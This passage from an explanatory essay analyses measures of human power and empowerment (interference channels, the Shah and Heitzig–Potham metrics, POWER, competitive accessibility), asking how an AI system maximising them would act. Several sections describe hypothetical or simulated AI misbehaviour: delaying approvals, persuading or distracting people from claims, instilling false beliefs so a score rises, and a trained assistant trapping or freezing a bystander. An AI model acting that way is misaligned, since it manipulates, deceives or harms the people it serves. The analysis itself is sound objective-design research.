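In the vote, the pair's coordinated power is larger than even the fixed sum. So when people can coordinate, the fixed sum may be too high, as in the other three rows, or too low, as here. If we hold Bob's vote at yes, Ann can only choose between a certain yes and a coin toss, so the calculation leaves out the option of moving both votes together. The sum of reachable options, which is 2 bits here, avoids this problem because it lets the other person act suitably.

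Capdepuy and colleagues sampled channels from a set of about 1.5 million, with two agents, two actions each and four possible results. Coordination at most doubled the capacity, and they found no exception in searches with other numbers of actions and results. They have not proved that this limit always holds, but they point to a 1987 theorem that puts the same limit on a related gain in Gaussian channels. Coordination reaches this limit in the vote with a coin toss.

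To coordinate, Ann and Bob need to act on something they share, such as a plan or a signal. Capdepuy and colleagues proved that coordination adds nothing to the pair's total once we leave out the information already in that shared source. If Ann and Bob always vote as a plan tells them to, the result carries 1 bit about the plan and no further information about either of them, so whoever wrote the plan controls the vote. Coordinated joint power is therefore an ambiguous measure of human power, because it is the same whether Ann and Bob agreed on the plan or somebody else imposed it.

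A common signal can still help people share control. If Ann and Bob both flip the staircase switches at random, each person's flips hide the other's. If both flip at the same rate, they do best by flipping about one time in eight, which gives each of them roughly 0.21 bits. If they instead use the signal to take turns, with each person leaving their switch alone during the other's turn, they each control the lamp half the time and average 0.5 bits.

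Capdepuy and colleagues also compared the two capacities for their agents on a line of cells. Agents standing side by side have 2.5 bits if they act independently and 2.58 if they coordinate. With one empty cell between them, they have 2.92 and 3 bits, and with two empty cells they have 3.17 either way. If each agent must step left or right instead of staying put, they have exactly 2 bits at every distance, with or without coordination. This restriction removes the interference by giving every pair of moves a different result, but the pair loses between 0.5 and 1.2 bits.

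They expect that agents who each try to raise their own information would either begin to coordinate or move to places where they do not interfere with each other. Their model covers two agents that see everything, planning one step ahead in a world with no memory, and they say the results may not carry over to richer settings.

### When each person has an outcome of their own

Ann and Bob may instead work in neighbouring rooms, where each cares about their own temperature but some heat passes through the wall. Information theorists call this an interference channel, in which each sender has its own receiver but its signal also reaches the other receiver.

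If Y₁ is Ann's room and Y₂ is Bob's, the noise sum becomes I(X₁;Y₁) + I(X₂;Y₂). This is still an undercount when people act independently, because observing both rooms tells us at least as much about Ann's action as observing only her room. If a tenth of each signal's power reaches the other room, the noise sum is 2.81 bits and joint power over both rooms is 3.88 bits. But the fixed sum is no longer always an overcount. If Ann's switch works Bob's lamp and his works hers, neither can affect their own lamp while the other's action is fixed, so the fixed sum is 0, while joint power is 2 bits.

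Shah and colleagues built their measure of group empowerment on the interference channel. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out what would happen if no agent did anything, and how much a small action by any agent at any moment would change each agent's later state.
2. For each agent, treat its effect on its own state as the signal, and treat other agents' effects on that state as noise, on top of some fixed sensor noise.
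3. Give each agent a limited budget of action, and find the way of spreading it that gets the most information across.
4. Repeat step 3 for one agent after another, since each agent's best choice changes the noise for the others, and stop when no agent's choice changes any more.

Step 3 uses water-filling, which treats the noise levels as the heights of a tank's floor and the agent's budget as water poured into the tank. If an agent has a budget of 10 units and can act in two independent directions, one with noise 1 and the other with noise 5, the surface settles at a height of 8. The agent therefore puts 7 units into the quieter direction and 3 into the noisier one. If the noisier direction had noise 15, the water would not reach it, and all 10 units would go into the quieter one.

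Step 4 ends in a Nash equilibrium, since each agent's way of spreading its budget is the best reply to the others'. Each round requires adding up the interference on every agent from every other agent, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of agents. For 125 agents, that is 15,500 effects per round. In the flock that Shah and colleagues simulated, however, effects between agents in the closest of four distance bands were on average about 700 times as strong as those in the next band. Only about a tenth of the pairs fell in the closest band, so the calculation could safely ignore most pairs.

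Each agent's figure resembles I(X₁;Y), the information that gets through when everyone else counts as noise, so adding the figures would give a noise sum. Unlike separately maximised figures, these are consistent with one another, because in equilibrium the behaviour that counts as noise for one agent is the behaviour on which the other agents' figures are based. Within the approximations of the method, the total therefore cannot exceed joint power. It would not count the prize ten times, but it could fall far short of joint power.

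The shortfall can depend on which equilibrium the calculation reaches. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 15 units of signal power to spread over two radio frequencies with unit noise, and each signal reaches the other's receiver at full strength. If both spread their power evenly, each gets 0.91 bits. If Ann keeps to one frequency and Bob to the other, each gets 2 bits. Both arrangements are equilibria because neither person gains by changing alone. The total is therefore 1.83 or 4 bits, depending on where the calculation starts, while joint power is 4 bits either way. Shah and colleagues cite conditions under which the calculation reaches the same equilibrium from any start, but this example does not meet them.

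### Pendulums and flocks

Shah and colleagues then simulated agents that each act to increase their own empowerment. Each agent controlled a motor at the hinge of one of two pendulums, whose tips were connected by an elastic tendon, and its empowerment concerned only its own pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the other one down. When the motors were closer in strength, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than when one agent dominated. With a maximum torque below about 0.5, neither pendulum reached the top.

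In a variant, the right-hand agent acted to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum then stood upright over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some too weak to get it upright without help. The weaker agent's power in this case depends on the other agent's help, so it is possible but not guaranteed.

The flock had 125 agents moving at constant speed, with a built-in tendency to turn the same way as their neighbours. With only that tendency, they all ended up heading in one direction, and their average empowerment fell steadily as each lost the ability to set its own course. When each agent also steered to keep its own empowerment high, the flock settled into a band with two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

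In a third simulation with 100 agents, one agent pursued its own empowerment and the other 99 also acted to increase it. The 99 aligned with one another, and the agent they were helping moved in the opposite direction. Its empowerment rose, but Shah and colleagues describe the group as giving up its own freedom of direction to achieve this.

The things agents pay attention to seem to matter as much as the quantity they maximise. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with a 2019 simulation in which agents maximised the number of different views they could come to see, and formed a single flock heading the same way. Both simulations reward keeping many futures open, but the 2019 simulation measures futures by what an agent sees, while Shah and colleagues measure them by its heading. As with the Treaty of Rome votes, the result depends on what the modeller counts as an outcome.

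### What remains unsolved

El Gamal and Kim list the multiple-access channel as solved and the interference channel as open in general. Fifteen years later, according to *Enhancing Sum Capacity via Quantum and No-Signaling Cooperation Between Transmitters* (2025), nobody had found a general formula for the interference channel's capacity region based on a single use of the channel, even for two senders and two receivers. The three limits above are such a formula for the multiple-access channel.

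A receiver can sometimes do better than treating others as noise. In the fully open version of the two rooms, where each heater warms both rooms equally, the two receivers get equally good mixtures of the signals. Any receiver that can work out its own sender's message can then also work out the other one, so the limits are those of the shared office. Ann and Bob can together send 2.48 bits, instead of the 0.95 they can send when each receiver treats the other sender as noise. If the wall lets almost nothing through, treating the interference as noise barely reduces what they can send. The unsolved cases lie mostly in between. The best general method so far, which Te Sun Han and Kingo Kobayashi published in 1981, splits each message into a part that both receivers work out and a private part that the other receiver treats as noise. For Gaussian channels, a refinement of this method comes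 within one bit of the true region.

Cioffi (2026), in *The Gaussian Multiuser Channel Capacity Region*, claims a complete construction for all linear Gaussian channels, including interference channels. But Cioffi defines a memoryless channel more narrowly than usual, allowing a sender's signals to depend on one another within a block of any finite length but not across blocks. Even if the construction is correct, it covers only that model, so the general problem remains open.

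The gap matters less for measuring human power because the decoding methods require each receiver to know the code the other sender uses. Neighbours rarely arrange to turn their heaters up and down in a pattern that the people next door can recognise and subtract. The noise sum is probably more realistic for strangers, and the higher limits for people who can agree on a scheme. If we treat everyone's outcomes as one combined result, a standard algorithm gives the group's joint capacity for any channel with a finite list of actions and results, though the list of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of people. But nobody can yet calculate in general which combinations of individual control are possible at the same time when each person cares about a different part of the result.

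## What an AI system that maximises the sum would do

The overcount matters most when a system uses the sum to choose between actions, because the sum can rank two actions in the opposite order from joint power.

### A spare room or five heaters

Suppose an AI system manages a house with ten residents and can afford one of two jobs. It can clear a spare room, which any one resident may take for good, or mend the heaters in five residents' bedrooms, so that each of them can choose whether to have heat.

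The spare room works like the prize, so the sum is 10 bits and joint power is 3.46 bits. The heaters do not affect one another, so all 32 combinations can occur, and the sum and joint power are both 5 bits. A system that maximises the sum would clear the room, and one that maximises joint power would mend the heaters.

The two systems disagree when there are 4 to 9 heaters. With 100 residents, they disagree when there are 7 to 99. With only two or three residents, they don't disagree for any number of heaters, so a choice between one prize and some yes-or-no options cannot reveal the error in a group that small.

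The mistake gets worse when people's outcomes are more tightly linked. If the system could instead install ten switches for a single hall light, the sum would again be 10 bits, so the system would choose the switches over nine working heaters, even though joint power is 1 bit for the light and 9 bits for the heaters.

A plain sum of bits gives clearing the room the same score as ten heaters, although ten heaters would give every resident something of their own. This is a fault even if one prefers the room to five heaters because it gives all ten residents a chance, while five heaters leave five people with nothing new. A formula that protects the least powerful does not help if it starts from the same counts. With reachable bits in Heitzig and Potham's aggregate P and ξ = 1, the room scores −2.32 and the five heaters −2.91. The room scores higher because the formula counts all ten residents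 as having a real choice.

Having the system only tend towards the highest score does not help much either. In Heitzig and Potham's design, the probability of an action is proportional to 2^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the system favours high scores. With β = 1 and the sum as the score, the system is 32 times as likely to clear the room as to mend the heaters. With joint power as the score instead, it is about 2.9 times as likely to mend the heaters as to clear the room.

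### The incentive to keep goods unclaimed

Once a resident takes the spare room, the other nine lose an option that the sum had counted for each of them. The same effect appeared in the village plot with 16 uses, where a claim lowered the sum by 36.9 bits but joint power by only 3.3 bits.

Suppose any of n people could claim a good that has m uses, and nobody can undo a claim. Before the claim, the sum is n log₂(m + 1). Afterwards it is log₂ m, because only the holder still has a choice. The sum therefore falls by roughly (n − 1) log₂ m, while joint power falls by roughly log₂ n. The fall in the sum grows in proportion to the number of people and also with the number of uses. So the more uses a good has, the more a system that maximises the sum gains by keeping it unclaimed.

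Suppose the system can have a clinic built on the plot, so that no villager can claim it. The clinic gives each of the ten villagers a choice of whether to see a doctor. One villager's choice doesn't limit another's, so the sum and joint power are both 10 bits. If the plot is left free, the sum is 40.9 bits and joint power is 7.3 bits. A system that maximises the sum would therefore leave the plot free, while one that maximises joint power would build the clinic.

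The system has an incentive to keep the plot claimable but unclaimed. If it refused every claim, nobody could reach the plot, and an accurate count would drop to zero. It gains more by allowing claims but making them rare. It could persuade people that they do not want the plot, distract them, or let everyone believe that somebody else needs it more, because none of these methods removes an option from anyone's count.

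If the system has to approve each claim, it could also raise the sum by delaying approval. Each year of waiting is worth 36.9 bits to it, so to postpone a claim by a year it would give up 36 people's secure yes-or-no options for that year, whereas a system that maximises joint power would give up three. The sum is highest when approval takes as long as possible while still leaving the plot within the horizon over which the system counts options.

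Heitzig and Potham derive a milder form of delay for their own objective. In their example, one person orders the robot to do A or B but makes a mistake one time in ten, and the robot can ask for confirmation. The discount factor is 0.99 per step. If the robot obeys at once, the person's goal-attainment capability is 0.891. One request for confirmation raises it to 0.964 because it catches most mistakes. A second lowers it to 0.958, because the extra waiting and the risk of wrongly failing to confirm outweigh the benefit of catching the few remaining mistakes. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. They add that delaying an irreversible action leaves the person able to decide for longer, but that the robot will eventually obey, since otherwise the person would never have had the choice. This limit holds because their measure takes account of what the robot will do. With one person,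 the person who waits is also the one who benefits, whereas when the sum counts one plot ten times, nine other people's unused options outweigh the wishes of the one who wants to build.

Some reluctance to see goods used up is sensible. Joint power also falls when somebody claims the plot, and a careful trustee would hesitate to let anyone build on the last open land in a village. A system that maximises the sum would also have a reason to favour lending over ownership, because everybody has the option of using a borrowed tool again once it is returned. The problem is that the sum gives these considerations more weight the more people could have made a claim, however few of them want to.

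### An assistant, a user and a bystander

I know of no system in use that maximises such a sum, so the best evidence comes from simulations.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that tries to help only the user. In the basic version, the user and the bystander each have to touch a key and then reach a star. Both can stand on the star at once, so one person's success doesn't prevent the other's. They cannot walk through each other or move the blocks in their way.

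In some grids the assistant has a body and can push blocks, and sometimes pull them too. In others it has no body and can move any block, and in one version it can also freeze the bystander for four steps. Yang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for raising the user's empowerment or one of three similar measures, such as the number of states the user can reach. The assistant never sees either person's goal.

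In all four example grids, the assistant learned to help the user at the bystander's expense. In one, a block was confining the user, and the assistant pushed it into a corridor, trapping the bystander. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much, and the assistant could have pulled the block back afterwards but never did. Where it could freeze the bystander, it did so more often as training went on.

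Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the star around one of these grids to make 110 layouts. In 106 of them, the user gained empowerment and the bystander lost it. The other four all had the star in the corridor. The 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, uses 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four conditions. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts across the conditions. An assistant that worked towards the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%, so the harm is not limited to assistants that maximise empowerment. These rates do not show how often it would happen in an ordinary building, because the program that generates the layouts starts the user where blocks can hem them in and keeps the bystander's path clear.

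In the test closest to maximising the sum, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. This largely solved the problem, though they had expected it to be too simple to do so. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. (An appendix to the paper's first version gives 51 layouts with an increase and 55 without, which would be 48%, so "about half" is safer.) Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended only about 2% higher than with an assistant that acted at random.

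The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected less. Yang and colleagues see the user's loss as a drawback in an assistant meant for the user, though they allow that accepting it might serve people better overall. Including the bystander in the total clearly helps compared with ignoring them, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether adding the two figures is the right way to include them.

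### Why the experiment does not test the overcount

The revised paper sets out how it estimates each person's empowerment:

1. The person takes one particular action, while everyone else moves at random.
2. For the remaining steps of a three-step horizon, everyone moves at random, including the person.
3. After many repetitions, the program records how often the person ended up in each cell.
4. It does the same for every other first action, then calculates how many bits the final cell carries about the first action.

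This treats other people as noise, and it assumes the same random behaviour for the bystander when measuring the user as when measuring the bystander. Under those conditions the information inequalities guarantee that the sum cannot exceed joint power. (Using a limited number of simulated runs pushes the estimates up a little, because chance differences between runs look like control.)

The method undercounts a person's options even when that person is alone. On open floor with five possible moves, somebody who chooses all three steps can reach 25 cells, which is 4.64 bits. If only the first step is a choice and the other two are random, the figure is 0.71 bits.

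The same approach would avoid the mistake in the house with the spare room. Suppose every resident tries for the room half the time at random and a fair draw decides who gets it. Each resident's figure is then 0.108 bits, and the total for all ten is 1.08 bits, compared with 5 bits for the five heaters. A system using this estimate would mend the heaters, which also have the greater joint power, but it would value the room at less than a third of its joint power of 3.46 bits.

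The grids could hardly have revealed an overcount. They contain only two people, too few for overcounting to change the choice between one prize and some yes-or-no options. The only thing in them that one person can use up is space in a corridor.

### Two meanings of "joint empowerment"

Yang and colleagues call their combined objective "joint empowerment", although it is a sum of separate figures. They credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but in that paper joint empowerment is the channel capacity from all the agents' actions, taken together, to the next state of the world. That capacity is the noisy form of joint power.

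The two meanings give different values for the staircase lamp. If Ann and Bob both flip their switches at random, a sum of the kind Yang and colleagues use is 0 bits, while the capacity of both actions together is 1 bit.

Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted to train teams of artificial agents to adapt when a partner changed its behaviour, rather than to help people, and they added empowerment to the reward for the team's task. They describe joint empowerment as the empowerment of the group seen as a single organism, and note that it is an upper bound on each agent's own. One advantage is that joint empowerment covers the whole group at once, whereas the number of calculations needed to measure every agent's influence on every other grows with the square of the group's size. They report higher rewards, reached sooner, in three cooperative tasks, including one where agents had to spread out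 over separate landmarks without colliding. It does not matter which agent holds the power, because they all share one reward, but among people it matters a great deal.

None of these experiments compares a summed objective with a joint one. Yang and colleagues compare the sum with the user's empowerment alone, van der Heiden and colleagues compare their measures with methods that use no empowerment, and Heitzig and Potham's experiment has only one person. A direct test would need at least four simulated people, a good that only one of them can take, and an assistant that must choose between making that good available and giving some of them secure options.

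### What Heitzig and Potham expect of their own objective

The table applies the different scores to the house, assuming for Heitzig and Potham's metric that each resident has a 50% chance of wanting the room, that ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, and that there is no discount for delay.

| Score | Clear the room | Mend five heaters | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of reachable bits | 10 | 5 | Room |
| P, using reachable bits | −2.32 | −2.91 | Room |
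| Joint power | 3.46 | 5 | Heaters |
| Sum of bits, others acting at random | 1.08 | 5 | Heaters |
| P, using Heitzig and Potham's capabilities | −3.27 | −2.91 | Heaters |

Their objective tends to disfavour contests. Giving the room to one resident outright would make P −3.25, slightly better than the −3.27 for leaving it open to all ten. The exponent ζ penalises uncertain success so heavily that one sure choice outweighs ten small chances. At ξ = 2 the two arrangements score almost the same, and at ξ = 3 the open room scores better, because the formula then gives more weight to the nine who would get nothing if one resident had the room.

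Heitzig and Potham themselves discuss how the system would divide a resource between two people. They offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis. Suppose m units of the resource give a person f(m) bits of power. They expect a near-equal split if each extra unit adds the same number of bits or fewer than the last, and even if it adds somewhat more. The system would favour one person only if the returns rise so steeply that 2^(−ξf(m)) stops being convex. Differentiating twice turns this into a condition on f. The function is convex wherever

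f″ ≤ ξ ln 2 × (f′)²

A larger ξ makes the condition easier to meet, which agrees with the remark in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper that a larger ξ makes the split more equal.

Suppose that f(m) = m²/10, so that a little of the resource is nearly useless and a lot is very useful. With 10 units to share, an equal split gives each person 2.5 bits and a P of 1.5, while giving everything to one person gives a P of about 0. With only 2 units, P is −0.90 for the equal split and −0.81 if one person gets both, so a system that maximises P would concentrate the resource. A system that maximises the sum of bits would give everything to one person in both cases. The argument seems right when each share belongs securely to one person, because then nothing is overcounted, but it does not cover a resource that the system leaves open to both.

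They also suggest that the system might lead people to hold false beliefs about one another. This could happen where people who predict each other correctly end up in a bad situation, and where a better one would not last if they knew the truth. Suppose Ann and Bob share a well, and each can take a moderate amount or pump hard. The number of goals each can then attain depends on both choices:

| | Bob is moderate | Bob pumps hard |
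|---|---|---|
| Ann is moderate | Ann 4, Bob 4 | Ann 1, Bob 5 |
| Ann pumps hard | Ann 5, Bob 1 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |

Ann and Bob can each attain more goals by pumping hard, whatever the other does. If they understand the situation, both pump hard and P is 0. If the system falsely convinces each that the other will copy whatever they do, both pump moderately and P rises to 1. The system could get the same result honestly by installing a meter that both can read, so that each really can respond to the other. But the honest method scores no higher, so the system would choose whichever was easier.

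As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose subtracting a penalty for the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system's own model predicts. This would discourage lying and give the system a reason to share its model. But they say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the system causes them only when they increase people's total power. That defence is weak because the score reflects what people lose by being deceived only if understanding their situation correctly is on the list of possible goals.

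Their metric resists one kind of manipulation better than a sum of reachable options would. If the system convinced a resident that trying for the spare room was pointless, so that they would not try even if they wanted it, that resident's capability for getting the room would fall from 0.2 to 0. The resident's count of reachable options would not change, because they could still take the room.

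## Corrections made person by person

Adding up people's reachable options goes wrong because each person's figure assumes that everyone else will make way. The simplest repair is to keep a separate figure for each person and change that assumption. The improved figures could go straight into Heitzig and Potham's aggregate P, which depends only on each person's power (an axiom they call Individualism). Several alternative assumptions would stop the sum from counting one prize ten times, but each has a drawback.

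### Counting only what people can guarantee

The most cautious figure counts a person's guaranteed options, which are the outcomes they can bring about whatever the others do. Measured in bits and added up across people, these figures never exceed joint power. For ten people around one prize, the total is 0.

The drawback is that every contested good scores zero. In the house with ten residents, a system that maximises guaranteed options would choose mending one heater over clearing the spare room, and it would rank clearing the room equal to doing nothing. Putting the same figures into P does not help, because with 0 bits for each resident, P is −3.32 whether or not the room is cleared.

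The phrase "whatever the others do" also needs a limit. Ann controls the heater in her bedroom, but Bob could cut the cable. If the modeller lists cable-cutting among Bob's actions, Ann cannot guarantee a warm room, and by the same reasoning almost nobody can guarantee anything. The modeller therefore has to leave out actions that law or custom forbids, so the total depends on a judgement about which rules people keep.

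A person's guaranteed options also increase when other people give things up. If Bob binds himself never to reach for the prize, Ann can guarantee either outcome, so the pair's total rises from 0 to 1 bit, while their joint power falls from 1.585 bits to 1. A system that maximises guaranteed options would have a reason to talk any nine of the ten residents out of their claims to the spare room.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper makes better use of a similar worst case by applying it only to the robot. In their model, people choose their actions as if the robot will do the worst thing its commitments still allow, an assumption Heitzig and Potham say is not meant to be realistic. It gives the robot a reason to make promises, such as labelling its buttons and then doing what the labels say, because each promise rules out some bad cases and lets people plan. This works because the robot's own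 options don't count towards the total, whereas a promise between Ann and Bob that secures one person's options uses up the other's.

### Averaging over what others might do

A contested prize is worth something to Ann even though she cannot be sure of getting it, and a probability can express how much. Goal-attainment capability, C, is one such probability. It averages over the goals the others might have, and in the 2025 paper all possible goals are equally likely.

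Suppose the list has two goals, having the prize and going without it. Each rival then claims the prize half the time, and a fair draw decides between people who claim it together. If Ann claims it, half the time Bob doesn't and she gets it. The other half of the time she has an even chance in the draw, so her chance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Bob's chance if he claims it is the same, so their chances add up to 1.5 for a single prize.

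For n people who each claim with probability q, somebody gets the prize unless nobody claims it, which gives a probability of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Everyone is equally likely to be the winner, so each person wins with 1/n of that probability. They can win only if they claim, so dividing by q gives the chance for somebody who does claim:

C = (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / (nq)

With ten people and q = ½, this is 0.20 each, and the chances add up to 2.0.

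They add up to more than one prize for the same reason that Cohen's ten people can each be free to leave a room that only one of them can leave. Ann's 0.75 applies when she certainly wants the prize and Bob may or may not, and Bob's applies in the reverse case. If we multiply each figure by q, the probability that the person wants the prize, we get 0.375 each, or 0.75 in total, which is the chance that somebody gets it. In general, the uncorrected chances add up to the probability that somebody gets the prize, divided by q. The overcount therefore grows as q falls, and with ten people and q = 0.02 the total is 9.1.

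Individual power, I, then converts the chances into bits. If C has no discount for delay, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow, and the exponent ζ is 2, each of the ten people has about 0.06 bits. Their chances add up to twice what one prize allows, but their bits add up to only about a sixth of joint power.

The exponent causes most of this reversal, because squaring a chance of 0.20 leaves 0.04. The logarithm also contributes. Without the squaring, the sum of bits could never exceed about 2.9 however many people joined, because log₂(1 + x) is roughly 1.44x when x is small and the chances never add up to more than 2. Joint power keeps growing with the number of people. With the squaring, the sum shrinks towards nothing:

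| People | Chance for somebody who claims | Sum of chances | Sum of I, in bits | Joint power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 6.66 |

A hundred people with access to one prize would therefore have less power in total than two would. This is a serious drawback for goods that many people could use but few ever need at the same time, such as a shared spare key or a village lifeboat.

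The prize counts for no more under P. When everybody has the same I and ξ is 1, P equals I minus log₂ n. The prize therefore raises P for the ten people by 0.06, from −3.32 to −3.27 after rounding, whereas a prize for each of them would raise it to −2.32.

These figures also depend on "go without the prize" being on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require the list to include a goal the person has already attained, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this rule for their purposes. If the prize were the only goal on the list, everyone would always claim it, each person's chance would be 0.1, and each would have log₂ 0.01, or −6.6 bits.

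### When a contested good has many uses

In the one-prize case, adding up people's power in bits gives too low a total, but this does not always hold. In the village plot example, any of ten people can claim the plot for one of 16 uses. Each villager's list has 17 goals, one for each use and one for going without, so any given rival will try to claim the plot 16 times out of 17. A villager who wants it for a particular use has about a 0.106 chance of getting it. With ζ = 2, the ten villagers' power adds up to 2.4 bits, well below their joint power of 7.3. With ζ = 1, it would add up to 14.3 bits, almost twice their joint power. Averaging over other people's behaviour does not prevent this overcount, but setting the exponent ζ to 2 does.

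The exponent also fails when there are enough uses. Each use adds about 0.01 to the sum inside the logarithm, so with 100 uses the villagers' bits add up to 10.1, just above their joint power of 10.0. With 1,000 uses, their bits add up to 34.6, while their joint power is 13.3.

The combined score P would then mislead a system too. At ξ = 1, P is 0.14 if the ten villagers have a free plot with 1,000 uses, and −0.32 if each villager instead has a secure choice between eight things of their own. A system guided by P would therefore leave the plot free, even though joint power is 13.3 bits for the plot and 30 bits for the secure choices. The formula counts the plot's 1,000 uses towards the power of all ten villagers, but at most one of them will ever choose between those uses.

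A modeller could produce or remove this result by listing the uses in more or less detail. Heitzig and Potham recognise the general problem that some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating each possible state of the world as one goal, so that nobody has to write a list of goals. This removes one arbitrary choice, but somebody still has to decide how much detail about the plot the states include.

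### Assuming equilibrium play

Averaging takes other people's behaviour as given. Another approach assumes that everyone responds as well as they can to everyone else. The multi-agent version of POWER shows what this does to the total. Stavrianos, who published the post about it under the name midco, defines it for what game theorists call a Bayesian game:

1. Each player receives a type, which fixes what they want.
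2. The players choose their actions independently, following strategies that may depend on their types.
3. Each player receives a reward that depends on everybody's actions and on their own type.

A player's POWER is then

E[ max f(t, a, σ) ]

Here f is the reward a player of type t expects from action a when the others follow strategies σ. The formula takes the reward from the best action for each type and averages it over the types.

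In a constant-sum game, the players' total POWER is at least the constant, c, because each player's best reply earns at least as much as their current strategy. The expected rewards from best replies add up to total POWER, and those from current strategies add up to c. The two totals are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making a best reply.

In Matching Pennies, Ann wins if the two coins match and Bob wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so c is 1. If both always show heads, Ann's best reply to Bob is heads and Bob's best reply to Ann is tails. Each reply would earn 1, so total POWER is 2, although only one of them can win. In equilibrium, both toss their coins, so neither can expect more than 0.5 whatever they show, and total POWER is 1.

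Stavrianos notes that total POWER tends to fall as people play better, but not at every step. Suppose Bob always shows heads and Ann tosses her coin. Ann could win every time, so her POWER is 1, while Bob's is 0.5. Ann then improves by always showing heads, and she wins every game. But she is now as predictable as Bob, so his POWER rises to 1 and the total rises from 1.5 to 2.

Suppose all ten people want the prize and getting it is worth 1. If nobody reaches for it, any one of them could have it, so total POWER is 10, which is the original mistake. In equilibrium everybody reaches, each person's chance is one in ten, and the total is 1. If each person wants the prize only half the time, each claimant's chance of getting it is 0.20. POWER multiplies this by the one-half probability of wanting the prize, so the total is again almost exactly 1, rather than the 2.0 that the unweighted chances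 gave.

The correction works because a player in equilibrium is already taking their best action, so their POWER is just the reward they can expect. Averaging over types gives some weight to having options that suit different wants, but the measure no longer separates what people could do from what they will get.

A second cost is that many games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose the prize is fragile, and if Ann and Bob both grab it, it breaks and costs each of them 1. There are three equilibria:

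| Equilibrium | Ann's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann grabs, Bob holds back | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob grabs, Ann holds back | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each grabs half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total POWER for the same two people and the same prize can thus be 0 or 1, and nothing about the prize determines which. Total POWER also varies for the door that needs two keys. If each person gains 1 when it opens, the total is 2 in the equilibrium where both turn their keys. It is 0 in the equilibrium where neither does, because neither can open the door alone.

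The door example is also relevant to Stavrianos's conjecture that when all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the sum of what each could get in the best case. Here each player gets 1 in the best case, so the conjecture fails unless it also assumes that people settle on the better equilibrium. The follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports only a partial result for games of this kind.

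Heitzig and Potham (2025) do not assume equilibrium, and one reason is that there can be several equilibria. Instead, each person in the robot's model has fixed beliefs about how others behave, based partly on social norms. The robot can then work out each person's likely behaviour separately before choosing its own. This is also more realistic than assuming equilibrium, since people often misjudge one another.

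But fixed beliefs can give odd results. If Ann and Bob each believe that the other always grabs the fragile prize, neither tries for it, and both have a C of 0 for a prize that either could pick up. Heitzig and Potham say that their equations can also have several solutions in worlds where the same situation can recur, although they conjecture that a known technique would pick out one of them.

### Dividing contested options

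The simplest correction gives each of the ten people a tenth of the prize. Transport planners have developed this idea furthest, because they face the same problem when they measure how many jobs people can reach.

The usual measure, which goes back to Walter Hansen in 1959, adds up the jobs people can reach from each zone of a city, giving less weight to those further away. It counts each job once for every zone from which people can reach it. Some zones in Beijing and Montréal score more than a million jobs, but Soukhov, Páez and colleagues (2023) argue in *Introducing spatial availability, a singly-constrained measure of competitive accessibility* that the meaning of such a score depends on how many people want the jobs. Their alternative divides the jobs at each workplace among the zones, in proportion to each zone's population and how easily its residents can travel to that workplace.

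They test it on a made-up region with 210,000 jobs at three employment centres. The first centre has 100,000 jobs and is 15 minutes from town A and 30 minutes from town B. After a discount for travel time, A has the equivalent of about 11,157 people seeking work there and B has 7,468, while the distant town C has almost nobody. A therefore receives about 60% of the centre's jobs. Adding up the shares from all three centres gives:

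| Town | People | Jobs by Hansen's measure | Jobs after division | Jobs per person after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 27,292 | 66,834 | 1.34 |
| B | 150,000 | 27,292 | 133,203 | 0.89 |
| C | 10,000 | 2,240 | 9,963 | 1.00 |

Hansen's measure makes A and B look equally well placed, although B has three times as many people looking for work. It would also give a total of 630,000 jobs if travel cost nothing, because each town could then reach all 210,000. After division, the shares add up to 210,000 whatever the cost of travel. Soukhov, Pereira and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *A family of accessibility measures derived from spatial interaction principles* by requiring the shares to add up to a known total. Their stricter version also matches the number of workers, and they describe it as measuring realised access. As with POWER in equilibrium, the tighter constraint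 means that the measure reflects results rather than opportunity.

Division is right only for rivalrous goods. The 2023 paper accepts full counting for a national park with plenty of space, and *Multimodal spatial availability* contrasts such goods with jobs, which are gone once somebody takes them. But the staircase lamp is not rivalrous, so this rule would count it in full for both Ann and Bob. The total would still be 2 bits, although together they control only 1.

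Division gives the correct total of one for the prize. It also removes the incentive to keep the village plot unclaimed, because the total is 16 both before the claim, when each of the ten villagers is credited with 1.6 uses, and afterwards, when the claimant is credited with all 16.

Division works only if the system adds options without first taking logarithms. With logarithms, each villager has log₂(1 + 1.6), or 1.38 bits, and the ten have 13.8 in total, nearly twice their joint power. For the single prize, the same calculation gives 1.4 bits, less than half of joint power. A system that uses division therefore can't measure options in bits, so it loses the extra weight that bits give to people who have few options.

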